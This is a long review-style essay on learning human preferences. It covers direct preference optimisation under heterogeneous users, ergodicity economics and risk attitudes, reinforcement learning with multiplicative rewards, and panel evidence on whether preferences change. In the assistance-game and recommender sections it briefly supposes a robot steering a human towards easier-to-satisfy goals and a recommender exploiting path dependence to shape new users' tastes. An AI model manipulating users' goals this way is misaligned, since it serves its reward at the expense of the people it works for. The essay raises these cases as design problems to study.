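Direct preference optimisation makes the same assumption as a pooled reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) identifies the step where the assumption enters. If users differ, the policy with the highest average reward depends on the average difference in reward between two answers, but the comparisons only show the average probability of choosing one of them. The derivation converts between the two with a formula that works for one user but not for a mixture. If the reward difference is 6 for half the users and −2 for the others, the average difference is 2, which the formula converts to a probability of 88%. The actual probability is the average of 99.8% and 11.9%, or about 56%. The same gap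 appears if one person has these two reward differences at different times.

Shirali and colleagues showed that direct preference optimisation follows the Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often it is preferred to the alternatives. Its results therefore depend on which alternatives the researchers included. In one example, raising a third answer's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reversed the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. Pairing each comparison with another from the same user partly corrected the method. An exact correction required feedback from every type of user on every item, and could use only the items on which all types agreed.

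They conclude that being both accurate and data-efficient requires individual reward models, which take more compute to train and more storage. A fully personal model doesn't infer one person's preferences from other people's, so it doesn't need ergodicity, but it still needs stationarity. If the person in the earlier example changed their mind halfway through, their own model would also give a reward difference of 0.

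Collecting more data can make this problem worse. When someone chooses A 90% of the time, the standard error of an estimate from n comparisons is 0.3/√n, which is 0.1 after nine comparisons and 0.01 after 900. But at one comparison a day, 900 comparisons take about two and a half years, by which time the early ones may be out of date. Collecting all the comparisons in a single session avoids this but can't show whether the person's preferences change, a weakness that *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds in much of the work on moral preferences. A designer can add the date as an input or give old comparisons less weight, so here too the fixed score is an assumption made for convenience.

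### Separating preferences from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning fits one reward function to a person's whole record of behaviour. That function can't change over time unless the designer includes the date or the person's history in the state. The method also needs an assumption about how people turn their preferences into actions, which is harder to remove than the assumption of a fixed reward function.

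*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

Suppose someone eats cake every evening. They might want to do exactly what they do, and choose perfectly. They might want the opposite, and always choose the worst option by their own standards. Or they might want nothing, and follow a routine that no reward could alter. These explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation can't separate them. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Without further assumptions, a system that acts on its best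 guess may incur a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't work here. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and each of the three above adds only a few lines to a program that does this. A realistic explanation seems to need much more, because it has to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay for chocolate, and how much for wine. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also gives an explanation about as simple as the original, but with the opposite goals. They proved this result about reversed signs assuming a reasonable programming language, but the claim that realistic explanations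 are longer is a conjecture they support with informal arguments.

Every method that infers preferences from choices needs an assumption that behaviour alone can't establish, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, assumes that people tend to choose what they value more and make fewer errors as the gap in value grows.

The argument also extends to behaviour that changes over time. If a policy changes from π₁ to π₂, then for any fixed reward function, one planner produces π₁ and another produces π₂, so no record of choices, however erratic, can prove that preferences changed. An observer who assumes a fixed planner can instead attribute every change to the reward. Behaviour alone therefore cannot test whether preferences are stationary.

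A change in someone's choices can have at least four explanations. Suppose a woman has ordered chicken from the same restaurant every Friday for a year, and one Friday she orders lentils. She may have decided to stop eating animals, which is a change in preferences. She may have read that the restaurant's chicken made people ill, which changes her beliefs. She may have tapped the wrong line, or she may have a vegetarian guest. An assistant that orders for her next week should choose lentils in the first case, chicken from somewhere else in the second, and the usual chicken in the other two. A few more Fridays would probably rule out the slip and the guest, but they wouldn't distinguish the new preference from the new belief, because she would order lentils from this restaurant either way. Asking her might distinguish them, and so might telling her that the report was false.

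### One hidden goal

In an assistance game, the robot can ask the human questions, but the standard version assumes that the human has one goal throughout. Suppose the human wants either A or B, the robot starts at even odds, and it assumes a 90% chance that the human picks what they want. Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9, so after ten such choices the odds are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to one. If the human then changes their mind and picks B every time, the robot needs ten choices of B to get back to even odds, and it would need a hundred if it had first seen a hundred choices of A.

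A designer can avoid this by telling the robot how the goal may change, so assuming a fixed goal is convenient for learning but not necessary. If the robot allows a 1% chance of a switch before each choice, its odds for A level off at about 88 to one, and two choices of B bring them back to roughly even, however long it had been watching.

A robot that assumes nothing can change the human's goal also has no reason to try to change it. If the robot's actions can change the goal, the designer has to decide whether the robot should serve the old goal or the new one. A robot rewarded for satisfying whatever goal the human has at the time could get more reward by steering them towards one that is easier to satisfy.

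### Counting clicks

A recommender trained on engagement can work even if users' tastes are unstable. A simple version predicts clicks from each user's recent history and retrains on fresh data, so it only needs the next few days to resemble the last few weeks. For a new user, it relies on data from other people, so the pooling problem returns.

A more ambitious version uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over months. Its state includes the user's history, and its rule for how actions change the state covers changes in taste. The method assumes that this rule stays fixed, because it uses past users' responses to predict those of future users. The reward is also fixed, at one point per click, but this is a design choice rather than a belief about what users want. Smart and colleagues' claim does not hold for this kind of system, which can optimise engagement while treating every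 user's tastes as changeable.

A long-horizon recommender can exploit path dependence. If listeners behave like the urn, and fans of station A click more than fans of station B, it can learn to play A to new users in their first weeks.

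## Ergodicity economics and the stability of risk preferences

A population average can mislead one person even if nobody's tastes change. The best-known case is money that compounds. The physicist Ole Peters and others have developed a research programme, ergodicity economics, to examine whether the averages economists use match what one person experiences over time. Peters argues that economists often attribute behaviour to personality when it comes from the way wealth grows. If he is right, an AI system that infers a user's attitude to risk from their choices may mostly be measuring the user's circumstances.

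### A bet that grows on average and ruins most players

Peters's standard example is a repeated coin toss in which heads multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. Expected wealth grows by 5% per toss, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who gets one head and one tail keeps 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what they had, a loss of about 5% per toss. Over many tosses, heads and tails come up about equally often, so almost every player's wealth shrinks at roughly that rate.

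Both figures are correct. A player who starts with 100 has four equally likely results after two tosses: 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, as 5% growth per toss implies, but three of the four are losses. After 100 tosses the average is about 13,150, nearly all of it from a few enormous fortunes, while the median player has about 0.5 and only 14% of players are ahead.

The game becomes worth playing if players can stake only part of their wealth. If they stake a fraction F, heads multiplies their wealth by 1 + 0.5F and tails by 1 − 0.4F. Expected growth is 0.05F per toss, so a player who cares only about the expected value stakes everything. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by

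(1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F) = 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²

which is largest when F is 25%. Gamblers and investors know this rule as the Kelly criterion, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956.

| Share of wealth staked | Expected growth per toss | Typical growth per toss | Average wealth after 100 tosses | Median wealth after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | +1.25% | +0.6% | 346 | 186 |
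| 50% | +2.5% | 0 | 1,181 | 100 |
| 100% | +5% | −5.1% | 13,150 | 0.5 |

### Why the best rule depends on how wealth changes

In an additive gamble, each result adds or subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on the player's wealth. After T rounds, wealth has changed by s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T, where each s is the result of one round. Dividing by T gives the average gain per round, which approaches the expected value of s as T grows. A player who always picks the gamble with the higher expected gain will therefore end up richer, given enough rounds. The right function of wealth to average is therefore the linear one, wealth itself.

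In a multiplicative gamble, each result multiplies wealth by a factor s, so final wealth is the starting wealth times s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T. Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

ln x(T) − ln x(0) = ln s₁ + ln s₂ + … + ln s_T

Dividing by T now gives a growth rate that settles at the expected value of ln s. For the coin toss this is (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6)/2, or about −0.053, so the player loses wealth in the long run. A player who wants wealth to grow as fast as possible should maximise the expected change in its logarithm.

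Peters and Adamou (2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, call functions like these ergodicity transformations. Changes in the transformed quantity are ergodic, so maximising their expected value also maximises long-run growth. For other kinds of wealth process, they derive the function from b(x), the size of the random swings at wealth x. Its slope must be proportional to 1/b(x), so that a swing counts equally at every level of wealth. Swings of constant size give a straight line, and swings proportional to wealth give a logarithm. Swings proportional to the square root of wealth give a square-root function, which Gabriel Cramer proposed in 1728 to describe how people value money. Such a function exists only if the average growth at each level of wealth also fits the swings in a particular way.

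Economists have used the same curves for centuries, but with a different meaning. In expected utility theory, a person's utility function represents how much each level of wealth is worth to them, and they choose the option with the highest expected utility. If the curve flattens as wealth rises, the person is cautious. Economists usually take the curve to describe the person, so it should stay the same when the gamble changes. Peters and Adamou take it to describe the situation and predict that it will change with the gamble.

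### Three experiments

To test this, researchers estimate a number, η, that sets how curved a person's utility function is:

u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η), or ln x if η = 1

Someone with η = 0 cares only about expected value, so they would value an even chance of ending up with 1,500 or 500 the same as a certain 1,000. Someone with η = 1 would value it the same as a certain 866, the square root of 1,500 × 500. If people maximise growth, η should be 0 in additive gambles and 1 in multiplicative ones. If η is a fixed trait, each person's η should be the same in both.

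*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) reports the first test, in which 18 people spent one day on additive gambles and another on multiplicative ones. Each day, the participants started with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, and lay in a brain scanner while nine abstract images changed their wealth. On the additive day, each image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner. On the multiplicative day, each image multiplied their wealth by a fixed factor, from about a half to about two. The participants then made 312 choices between two pairs of images, knowing that either image in the pair they chose was equally likely to count, but they did not see the results. At the end of the day, the computer picked ten of their gambles at random and applied the outcomes to their money.

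On average, η rose by 1.001 from the additive to the multiplicative day, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17. The most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15, so people were slightly more cautious than the theory predicts on both days. A simpler count fits the theory less well. It uses the 25 choices each day for which linear and logarithmic utility predict different decisions. Participants made the logarithmic choice 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, as predicted. On the additive day they made it 49% of the time, although the theory predicts they would mostly make the linear choice.

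In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) asked whether people intuitively aim for growth. They gave 81 economics students 80 online choices between two bets, showing the numbers instead of images. Except in ten easy checks, both bets had the same expected result, but one was safer. In the additive half, the two bets also had the same long-run growth. In the multiplicative half, the safer one always grew faster. For example, a bet that multiplies wealth by 1.3 or 0.8 has the same expected result as one that multiplies it by 1.1 or 1.0, but after one good and one bad result, the riskier bet has gained 4% and the safer one 10%.

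About half the students saw a clock counting up beside each question, though they had no deadline. The clock made no difference in the additive half of the experiment, but in the multiplicative half, students with a clock chose the safer bet significantly more often (P = 0.00007). This is weaker support for Peters than it first appears, because the team compared students with and without a clock and did not measure how much each person's attitude shifted between the two halves. If people aim for growth, it is also odd that the students without a clock, who felt free to think, did worse at achieving it. The team suggests that the students' training in expected values may explain this.

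The strongest evidence comes from Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*. They preregistered their predictions and analysis and recruited 68 people in Copenhagen, of whom 58 met the inclusion criteria. Eight of the ten excluded had failed to learn what the images did. The design followed that of Meder and colleagues, but the two sessions took place on the same day, with 160 choices in each. The screen always showed participants' current wealth, every choice changed it immediately, and the real payment was proportional to the final score.

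All 58 people were more risk-averse in the multiplicative session. For the group, η was 0.10 in the additive session (95% interval −0.08 to 0.27) and 1.06 in the multiplicative one (0.66 to 1.46). The participants did not know that the two sessions worked differently, so they must have adapted within minutes to what they saw. Differences in luck or in how much their wealth fluctuated did not explain the shift.

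People who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other. The correlation was 0.44, so a person's score in one session accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other (0.44² ≈ 0.19). But the average shift between sessions was about six times the standard deviation of the individual shifts, so in this experiment the kind of gamble affected caution far more than differences between people did.

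People may have been less uniform than the estimates suggest. The statistical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, which makes people look more alike than their own choices would. Participants also could not lose their own money, and nobody has yet tested a third kind of gamble. Peters co-wrote the 2026 study, and members of the other two teams have since joined Peters in defending the programme, so a replication by sceptics would be very useful.

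### The dispute with economists

Peters has accused economics of making "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no such assumption. It ranks gambles, including those a person faces only once, so it needs no average over people or over time. For example, a homeowner can use expected utility to decide whether to buy fire insurance, even though the house will either burn or not and the homeowner will never receive the average of the two outcomes.

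Peters and Adamou answer that it makes little sense to maximise an average that nobody receives. A person with linear utility would accept the coin toss every time and almost surely end up with nothing, so maximising expected utility can destroy actual utility. Doctor and colleagues are more convincing about what the theory assumes. If someone would accept near-certain ruin for a minute chance of an immense fortune, expected utility theory describes them correctly. Peters makes a stronger point when he suggests that few people are like that, but this is a claim about people rather than about the theory's logic.

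Choosing the process with the higher average growth rate can also be a mistake. Doctor and colleagues show this with two processes that each start with $10,000 and run for three rounds. Process A multiplies wealth by 0.001 every round, leaving a tiny fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 every round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance each round that it multiplies wealth by 10^−200,000 instead. Process B has a better than 99.9% chance of producing $10 million, but its average growth rate is far lower than A's because the rare loss is so extreme. Peters and Adamou define growth optimality for a player who waits long enough, and here a player would need about 7,000 rounds to have an even chance of suffering that loss. Their criterion is therefore reasonable only if a person's horizon is long compared with the time between rare events, and it may be wrong for a pensioner with one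 large decision to make.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, objects that the programme makes few testable predictions and that ordinary theory already covers its main result. Suppose shares return 6% a year on average with a volatility of 20%, and a safe account pays 2%. An investor who maximises growth sets the fraction of wealth in shares equal to the difference in returns divided by the squared volatility, which is 0.04/0.04, or 100%. Expected utility theory divides that figure by the investor's risk aversion, η, so an investor with η = 2 puts half into shares and one with η = 4 puts in a quarter. Growth maximisation is the case where η = 1, which is logarithmic utility.

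The two theories agree in that case but make different predictions when the gamble changes. A person with fixed logarithmic utility should keep η = 1 in an additive gamble, whereas a growth maximiser should switch to η = 0. Skjold and colleagues registered this prediction, and the results could have contradicted it, so the criticism that the programme cannot be tested no longer holds. Toda's other complaint is harder to answer. People also decide how much to spend when young, in middle age and in retirement, and a rule for making wealth grow doesn't specify when to spend it.

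Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, argue that ergodicity economics is old-fashioned growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification, and that it avoids the real problem because it applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches…"*, answer that uncertainty is large where their model operates, and that experiments can distinguish the two theories. In their *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay maintain that their criticism remains unanswered.

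Part of this disagreement may come from looking at different quantities, the player's average growth rate and the player's wealth. The standard deviation of the average growth rate falls from about 4.6 percentage points after 100 coin tosses to about 0.5 after 10,000. Meanwhile, wealth becomes less predictable, with one standard deviation growing from a factor of about 100 to a factor of nearly 10^20.

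Doctor and colleagues also criticise the experiment by Meder and colleagues, based on an early version of the paper. They argue that multiplicative gambles are harder to work out, and that people tend to avoid bets whose odds they can't judge, which could look like extra aversion to risk. Skjold and colleagues partly addressed this objection by showing people their wealth and the result of every choice. They also found that participants had learned the images equally well in both sessions.

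Another criticism is that Meder and colleagues analysed each choice as if it were the only one, although participants were paid for their final wealth. Suppose someone with a fixed logarithmic utility for final wealth has 1,000 points in an additive session and expects to gain another 9,000 later. An even chance of winning or losing 400 would leave them with 10,400 or 9,600, which they would value the same as a certain 9,992, so they would give up only 8 points to avoid the gamble. An analyst who considers only their present 1,000 points would expect someone with logarithmic utility to give up more than 80, and would conclude that this person is nearly risk-neutral. In a multiplicative session, later rounds multiply whatever they have now, so the same person would be as cautious in every round as logarithmic utility predicts from their current wealth.

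A single unchanging utility function could therefore produce much of the observed shift, at least if many later gains are still to come. Only ten gambles counted in the experiment by Meder and colleagues, which leaves less room for this explanation. Skjold and colleagues compared growth maximisation with a version of expected utility theory that fixes η for each choice, which they describe as one specific interpretation of the theory. Their result is strong evidence against that version, but weaker evidence against one that takes later rounds into account.

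### One aim behind two attitudes to risk

The two explanations have much the same consequence for value learning, because neither requires people's underlying preferences to change. Peters's theory concerns non-ergodic wealth, not non-ergodic preferences, and it assumes that people always want their wealth to grow. Meder and colleagues interpret the shift as "a stable preference for growing wealth over time". In the alternative explanation, people have a fixed utility for final wealth. In both cases, the best way to pursue the aim changes.

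The shift does not look like path dependence either. Half of Meder's participants had the multiplicative day first, and the order made no clear difference, although 18 people are too few to rule out a lasting effect. So these experiments are poor evidence that people's preferences are unstable. They do show that a learner can go badly wrong if it treats a risk attitude from one setting as a permanent trait.

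Suppose an assistant watches a user choose among additive gambles, and the user almost always picks the one with the higher expected gain. The assistant fits η = 0 and passes the accuracy test because it predicts similar choices very well. The user then lets it manage their savings, which grow and shrink like the coin toss. To maximise expected wealth, the assistant stakes all the savings on every toss. After 100 tosses, savings of 10,000 typically fall to about 50, whereas staking a quarter of them each time would typically grow them to about 18,600. This loss occurs even though the user's preferences never changed and the assistant made no error about the choices it had seen.

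Collecting data in both settings does not help if the learner pools it. A learner that averages 0 and 1 would estimate η = 0.5, which fits the user's choices in neither setting. An η of 0.5 means maximising the expected square root of wealth. In the coin toss, this leads to a stake of exactly 50%, at which the typical growth of the user's savings is zero.

A better learner would take the way wealth changes as an input, just as a reward model can take a date or a user's identity. It could then fit one aim for the user and work out the risk attitude that suits each setting. Since people also differ consistently, it should add a personal adjustment, which would make some users' stakes smaller than a quarter and others' larger. An assistant that assumed everyone was a perfect growth maximiser would ignore the evidence of these differences.

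Choices in two settings still can't establish what a person is aiming for. The person might want growth, or might have picked up one habit for sums of money and another for percentages. These explanations lead to different expected choices in a setting nobody has yet tried. If random swings are proportional to the square root of wealth, a growth maximiser should adopt η = 0.5, while someone with two habits has no reason to. Peters and Adamou suggest that their wider family of wealth processes could be used for such experiments. Even a positive result would only cover choices about points in a laboratory game. A user who needs next month's rent may reasonably refuse a bet that is excellent for long-run growth, and an assistant would do better to ask about the rent than to infer all the user's preferences from gambles.

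### Training a system to play the coin toss

A system that knows the user's aim can still fail if its training method maximises the wrong average. Standard reinforcement learning maximises expected total reward, so if the reward is money, it has the same weakness as the risk-neutral player. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the version of the coin toss where the player chooses how much to stake. The researchers used proximal policy optimisation, a popular training algorithm, for 100,000 practice games, then ran the trained policy 100 times for 1,000 tosses each, starting from 100.

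The median player finished with 0.00025, while the average over the 100 runs was 115. When the team ran the same policy a million times, the average rose to about 48,000 because a few runs were extremely lucky. The algorithm had done what its objective rewards, which was to find a policy with a high average, even though that policy ruined almost every player.

The team then changed the reward from the gain in money to the gain in the logarithm of money and kept the algorithm the same. The median rose to 5,645. This is still well below the roughly 50,000 that a constant stake of 25% would typically produce, and in some runs the agent got stuck staking nothing. But the result shows that an existing algorithm can pursue long-run growth if the designer gives it a suitable reward.

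Researchers have also tried average-reward reinforcement learning, which uses the average reward per step as the number of steps grows without limit. The method takes the expected value over possible histories before it averages over time, so the result is not a pure time average. In their 2026 review, Baumann and colleagues point out that an agent using this method would therefore also stake everything.

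A designer can work out the logarithm by hand for the coin toss, but in most tasks nobody knows how rewards will develop. The review covers three fixes for such tasks.

| Repair | How it works | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Learned transformation | Estimates an ergodicity transformation from recorded returns, then rewards changes in the transformed return | Needs a recorded run first, and ignores that the right function may vary with state and action |
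| Growth-rate objective | Mixes expected reward with the growth rate along a single run | Works only with a limited menu of actions, and adds two settings to tune |
| Temporal training | Makes the agent repeat the same choice many times within one training episode | Requires the agent to learn how states change over time, which is hard in complex tasks |

The learned transformation applies Peters and Adamou's recipe to data. The program first plays a run with everything staked and records how large the changes in return are at each level of return. It then fits a smooth curve to these sizes and uses it to build a function whose changes have roughly the same variance everywhere. With this function, the median in the coin toss was about 17,500. The earlier team also tried the idea on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a jointed arm to a target. It helped slightly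 with the pole. It made a large difference with the arm when the team lengthened part of it after training, which the ordinary method could not handle.

The growth-rate objective estimates growth directly, without the transformation, using a geometric mean (an average that multiplies results together) over a sliding window of recent steps. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the weight on growth relative to expected reward. With full weight on growth, the agent learned to win the coin toss. The geometric mean validly estimates long-run growth when rewards multiply, so a designer has to know or guess that they do.

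Temporal training leaves the reward unchanged and changes the agent's experience. If each training episode contains only one toss, a full stake looks good because it gains 5% on average. If an episode contains many tosses in a row, the lucky sequences that raise the average become so rare that the agent hardly ever sees one. It mostly sees results close to the typical one, so it learns to be more careful. The method therefore depends on the length of the episodes and the range of wealth in them.

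Researchers have tried all three only in fairly simple environments. They also lack an agreed way to measure how non-ergodic a task is, so a designer can't easily tell in advance whether a repair is worth the effort.

The repairs all start from a reward that somebody has already chosen, so they can't be used to discover what a user wants. If a value learner has correctly inferred that the user cares about the logarithm of wealth, standard training on that reward already gives the 25% stake. Taking another logarithm would distort the user's aim, whereas a learned transformation should be nearly linear and leave the reward effectively unchanged.

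Maximising long-run growth along one history is also not enough when users differ from the start. Baumann and colleagues imagine sending their delivery robot to either a small town or a big city, which have different risks of destruction. A policy that maximises the average over both places may be wrong in each, and the robot does better if it finds out where it is. An assistant that serves both cautious and adventurous savers has the same problem.

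## Evidence on how people's preferences change

In gambling experiments, people become more or less cautious within minutes of a change in how their wealth grows, so a change in someone's choices doesn't necessarily mean their preferences have changed. Researchers have studied whether preferences themselves change by asking people the same questions years apart, testing whether choosing something makes people like it more, and comparing groups with different histories. These methods detect different kinds of change, and some would miss even a strongly path-dependent preference.

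### Risk preferences over the years

The largest body of evidence on a single preference concerns appetite for risk. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled data from 33 panels of people who were surveyed repeatedly, with 579,114 respondents in total. The surveys used 358 measures of three kinds. In propensity questions, people say how willing they are to take risks. In frequency questions, they say how often they do risky things such as drinking or smoking. In behavioural tasks, they choose between gambles or play a simple game of chance.

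For each measure, the team correlated people's earlier results with their later ones, over gaps of up to about 20 years. A correlation of 1 means everyone kept their place in the ranking from most cautious to boldest. The team then used a statistical model to separate random error from real change. In the table, reliability is the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

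| Kind of measure | Reliability | Average correlation with other measures of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Most of the difference between two people's choices in a gambling task is noise. Reliability varied widely among the frequency measures, from 0.91 for smoking, where addiction helps to keep people consistent, to 0.18 for unethical behaviour. Some of the inconsistency was real change, since correlations fell as the gap between surveys grew. Correlations for self-described willingness to take risks were highest in middle age and lower among the young and the old.

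Averaging repeated sessions makes a noisy task more reliable. If the errors are independent, k sessions raise a reliability of r to kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), so five sessions of a typical gambling task would reach 0.63, about the same as one propensity measure. Even then, the two would not identify the same people as risk-takers. Correlations between measures of different kinds were about 0.1 or lower, and poor reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how closely measures agreed. A system that learned from a user's gambles and one that learned from the user's self-description could therefore reach very different conclusions, however much data they had. Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that the measures capture one underlying trait.

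Retest correlations also can't show that a preference is stationary. If everyone became two points more cautious between surveys, their ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be 1.

### Whether changed answers last

When someone gives a new answer to an old question, they may have changed their mind for good or only for the day. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, built a test to tell these apart. They compared two models of how a person answers:

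settled disposition: answer = personal baseline + temporary influence

active updating: answer = previous answer + new influence

In the settled model, the influence disappears and the person returns to their baseline. In the updating model, each new answer is the starting point for the next, as in a random walk. Three interviews are enough to compare the models, using the prediction

third answer = α + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

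Here β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the weight on the more recent one. If people have fixed baselines, the two earlier answers predict the third equally well, so φ is 0.5. If people update, the second answer contains everything useful in the first, so φ moves towards 1.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, which interviewed three panels three times each between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of the questions, and for most of the others φ was only a little above 0.5.

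One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If all these changes were slips or passing moods, the odd answer out would be as likely to be the first as the second, so about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have repeated their second answer at the third interview. The actual number was 147. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

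This count is probably too low, because the people who changed for good should be excluded before the rest are split evenly. If N people changed for good and half of the rest kept their second answer by chance, then N + (257 − N)/2 = 147, which gives N = 37. That is twice the earlier count, but still only 1.6% of the sample.

The results varied by question. All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change in individuals' views, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions. Support for legal marijuana was also rising, but the evidence of lasting change in individuals' views was weak, so most of the rise probably came from younger generations replacing older ones. People who started going to church or to bars tended to keep going, perhaps because they made friends there. On some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, there was no evidence of lasting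 change among people over 30.

The highest φ was 0.95, for confidence in the executive branch of the federal government, in the panel that spanned a change of president between the first two interviews. But these people may have changed their answers because they were judging a different president, not because they wanted something different from one.

In this method, measurement error pushes φ towards 0.5, which makes opinions look more settled than they are. The test also misses any shift that moves everyone alike, because α absorbs it. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) use a second method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, which helps with this second problem by fitting all three answers together. They treated each question in each panel as a separate case, for a total of 536. The comparison favoured the settled model in 71% of cases and the updating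 model in 16%, and was inconclusive in the rest. A simpler model, with fixed baselines and no change in the population average, fitted 83% of the cases acceptably. Over four years, then, most of these opinions look close to stationary.

Settled opinions could still be path-dependent. In the urn model of a self-reinforcing taste, every choice of station A makes the next choice of A more likely. After two draws, the chance that the third is A equals (1 + the number of As so far)/4. The first and second draws count equally, so φ is exactly 0.5, and the test would classify the urn as a settled disposition. The second method cannot distinguish them either, because its simplest settled model also fits the urn's averages and correlations perfectly. So even if adults have settled opinions, early accidents may have settled them. Kiley and Vaisey's settled model allows for this, since it assumes only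 that any updating took place before the study began.

*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses 428 measures from six panels that ran for much longer than four years. It finds that adults do change permanently, but that these changes are small compared with the differences between people. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, think researchers have disagreed about this mainly because they asked whether people change instead of how much. How much people change is more useful for a value learner to know. A 2% annual chance that a user permanently changes their mind hardly matters if a system will serve them for a month, but it adds up to about a one in three chance over 20 years.

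### Variation within one person

A population is non-ergodic when people have stable but different baselines, and people can also differ in how they fluctuate around those baselines. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) compared variation within individuals with variation across groups, using six samples of people who were each measured many times. The main result, as summarised in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data* (Speelman and McGann, 2020), was that the variance within individuals was two to four times the variance in the groups they belonged to.

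The relationship between two variables can also differ between a population and the individuals in it. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, gives the example of fear and avoidance. Across people the correlation was always positive, so more fearful people avoided more. But when researchers followed individuals over time, some showed no relationship, and a few were *more* likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid. An assistant that steered every anxious user away from what frightened them would be wrong about those few, and population data would not reveal the mistake.

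Fisher and colleagues worked mainly with emotions and symptoms, so their figures don't transfer directly to preferences.

### Whether choosing changes what people like

If choosing something makes a person like it more, then asking them to choose can change the preference being measured. Psychologists have tested for this effect since 1956 with the free-choice experiment. Participants rate a set of items such as music albums, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. Typically, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's falls. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having turned down something good, which people relieve by deciding that the rejected item wasn't so good.

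More than fifty years later, Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the same pattern appears even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose someone's true liking is 6 for album A and 8 for album B, and that every rating is one point too high or too low, with equal probability. Both albums can get a 7 in the first round if A is rated too high and B too low. The person then picks B, which they prefer. In the second round, A averages 6 and B averages 8. An experimenter would see that the ratings had moved two points apart and conclude that the choice had caused it.

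Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment 10,000 times with fixed preferences and found the same false effect. The effect was large when the two items had equal ratings and barely noticeable when one was rated much higher. Dissonance theory also predicts more change after hard choices than after easy ones, so for decades the artifact looked like confirmation of the theory.

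Researchers can remove the artifact in several ways. One is to have a control group rate everything twice *before* choosing. Their choices can't have affected their ratings, so any gap between chosen and rejected items in that group is an artifact, which the experimenter can subtract. Another is to make the choice uninformative, for instance by having people choose blind.

In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies that used such corrections, with 2,191 participants. An effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.32 to 0.49) remained, which is conventionally between small and medium. They found no sign that selective publication had produced it.

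Preference changes caused by making a choice may last for years. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) asked people to rate holiday destinations before and after hypothetical choices, and again two and a half to three years later. The change persisted, but only for choices people had made themselves.

Economists have found less evidence that choosing changes preferences. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) reports a preregistered online experiment with real payments. Participants first chose between a target lottery and an obviously better or worse one. For example, the target might pay £4.70 with 32% probability and £1.50 otherwise, while the worse alternative paid £4.50 instead of £4.70. This let the experimenters decide at random who would choose the target and who would reject it, without deceiving anyone.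 Everyone then chose between the target and a new lottery, with eight such pairs in all.

Among the 586 people in the main analysis, those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them an average of 6.05 times out of eight, and those who had earlier rejected them picked them 6.02 times. Nearly everybody preferred the target in four of the pairs, which left little room for an effect, but there was no clear difference in the harder pairs either.

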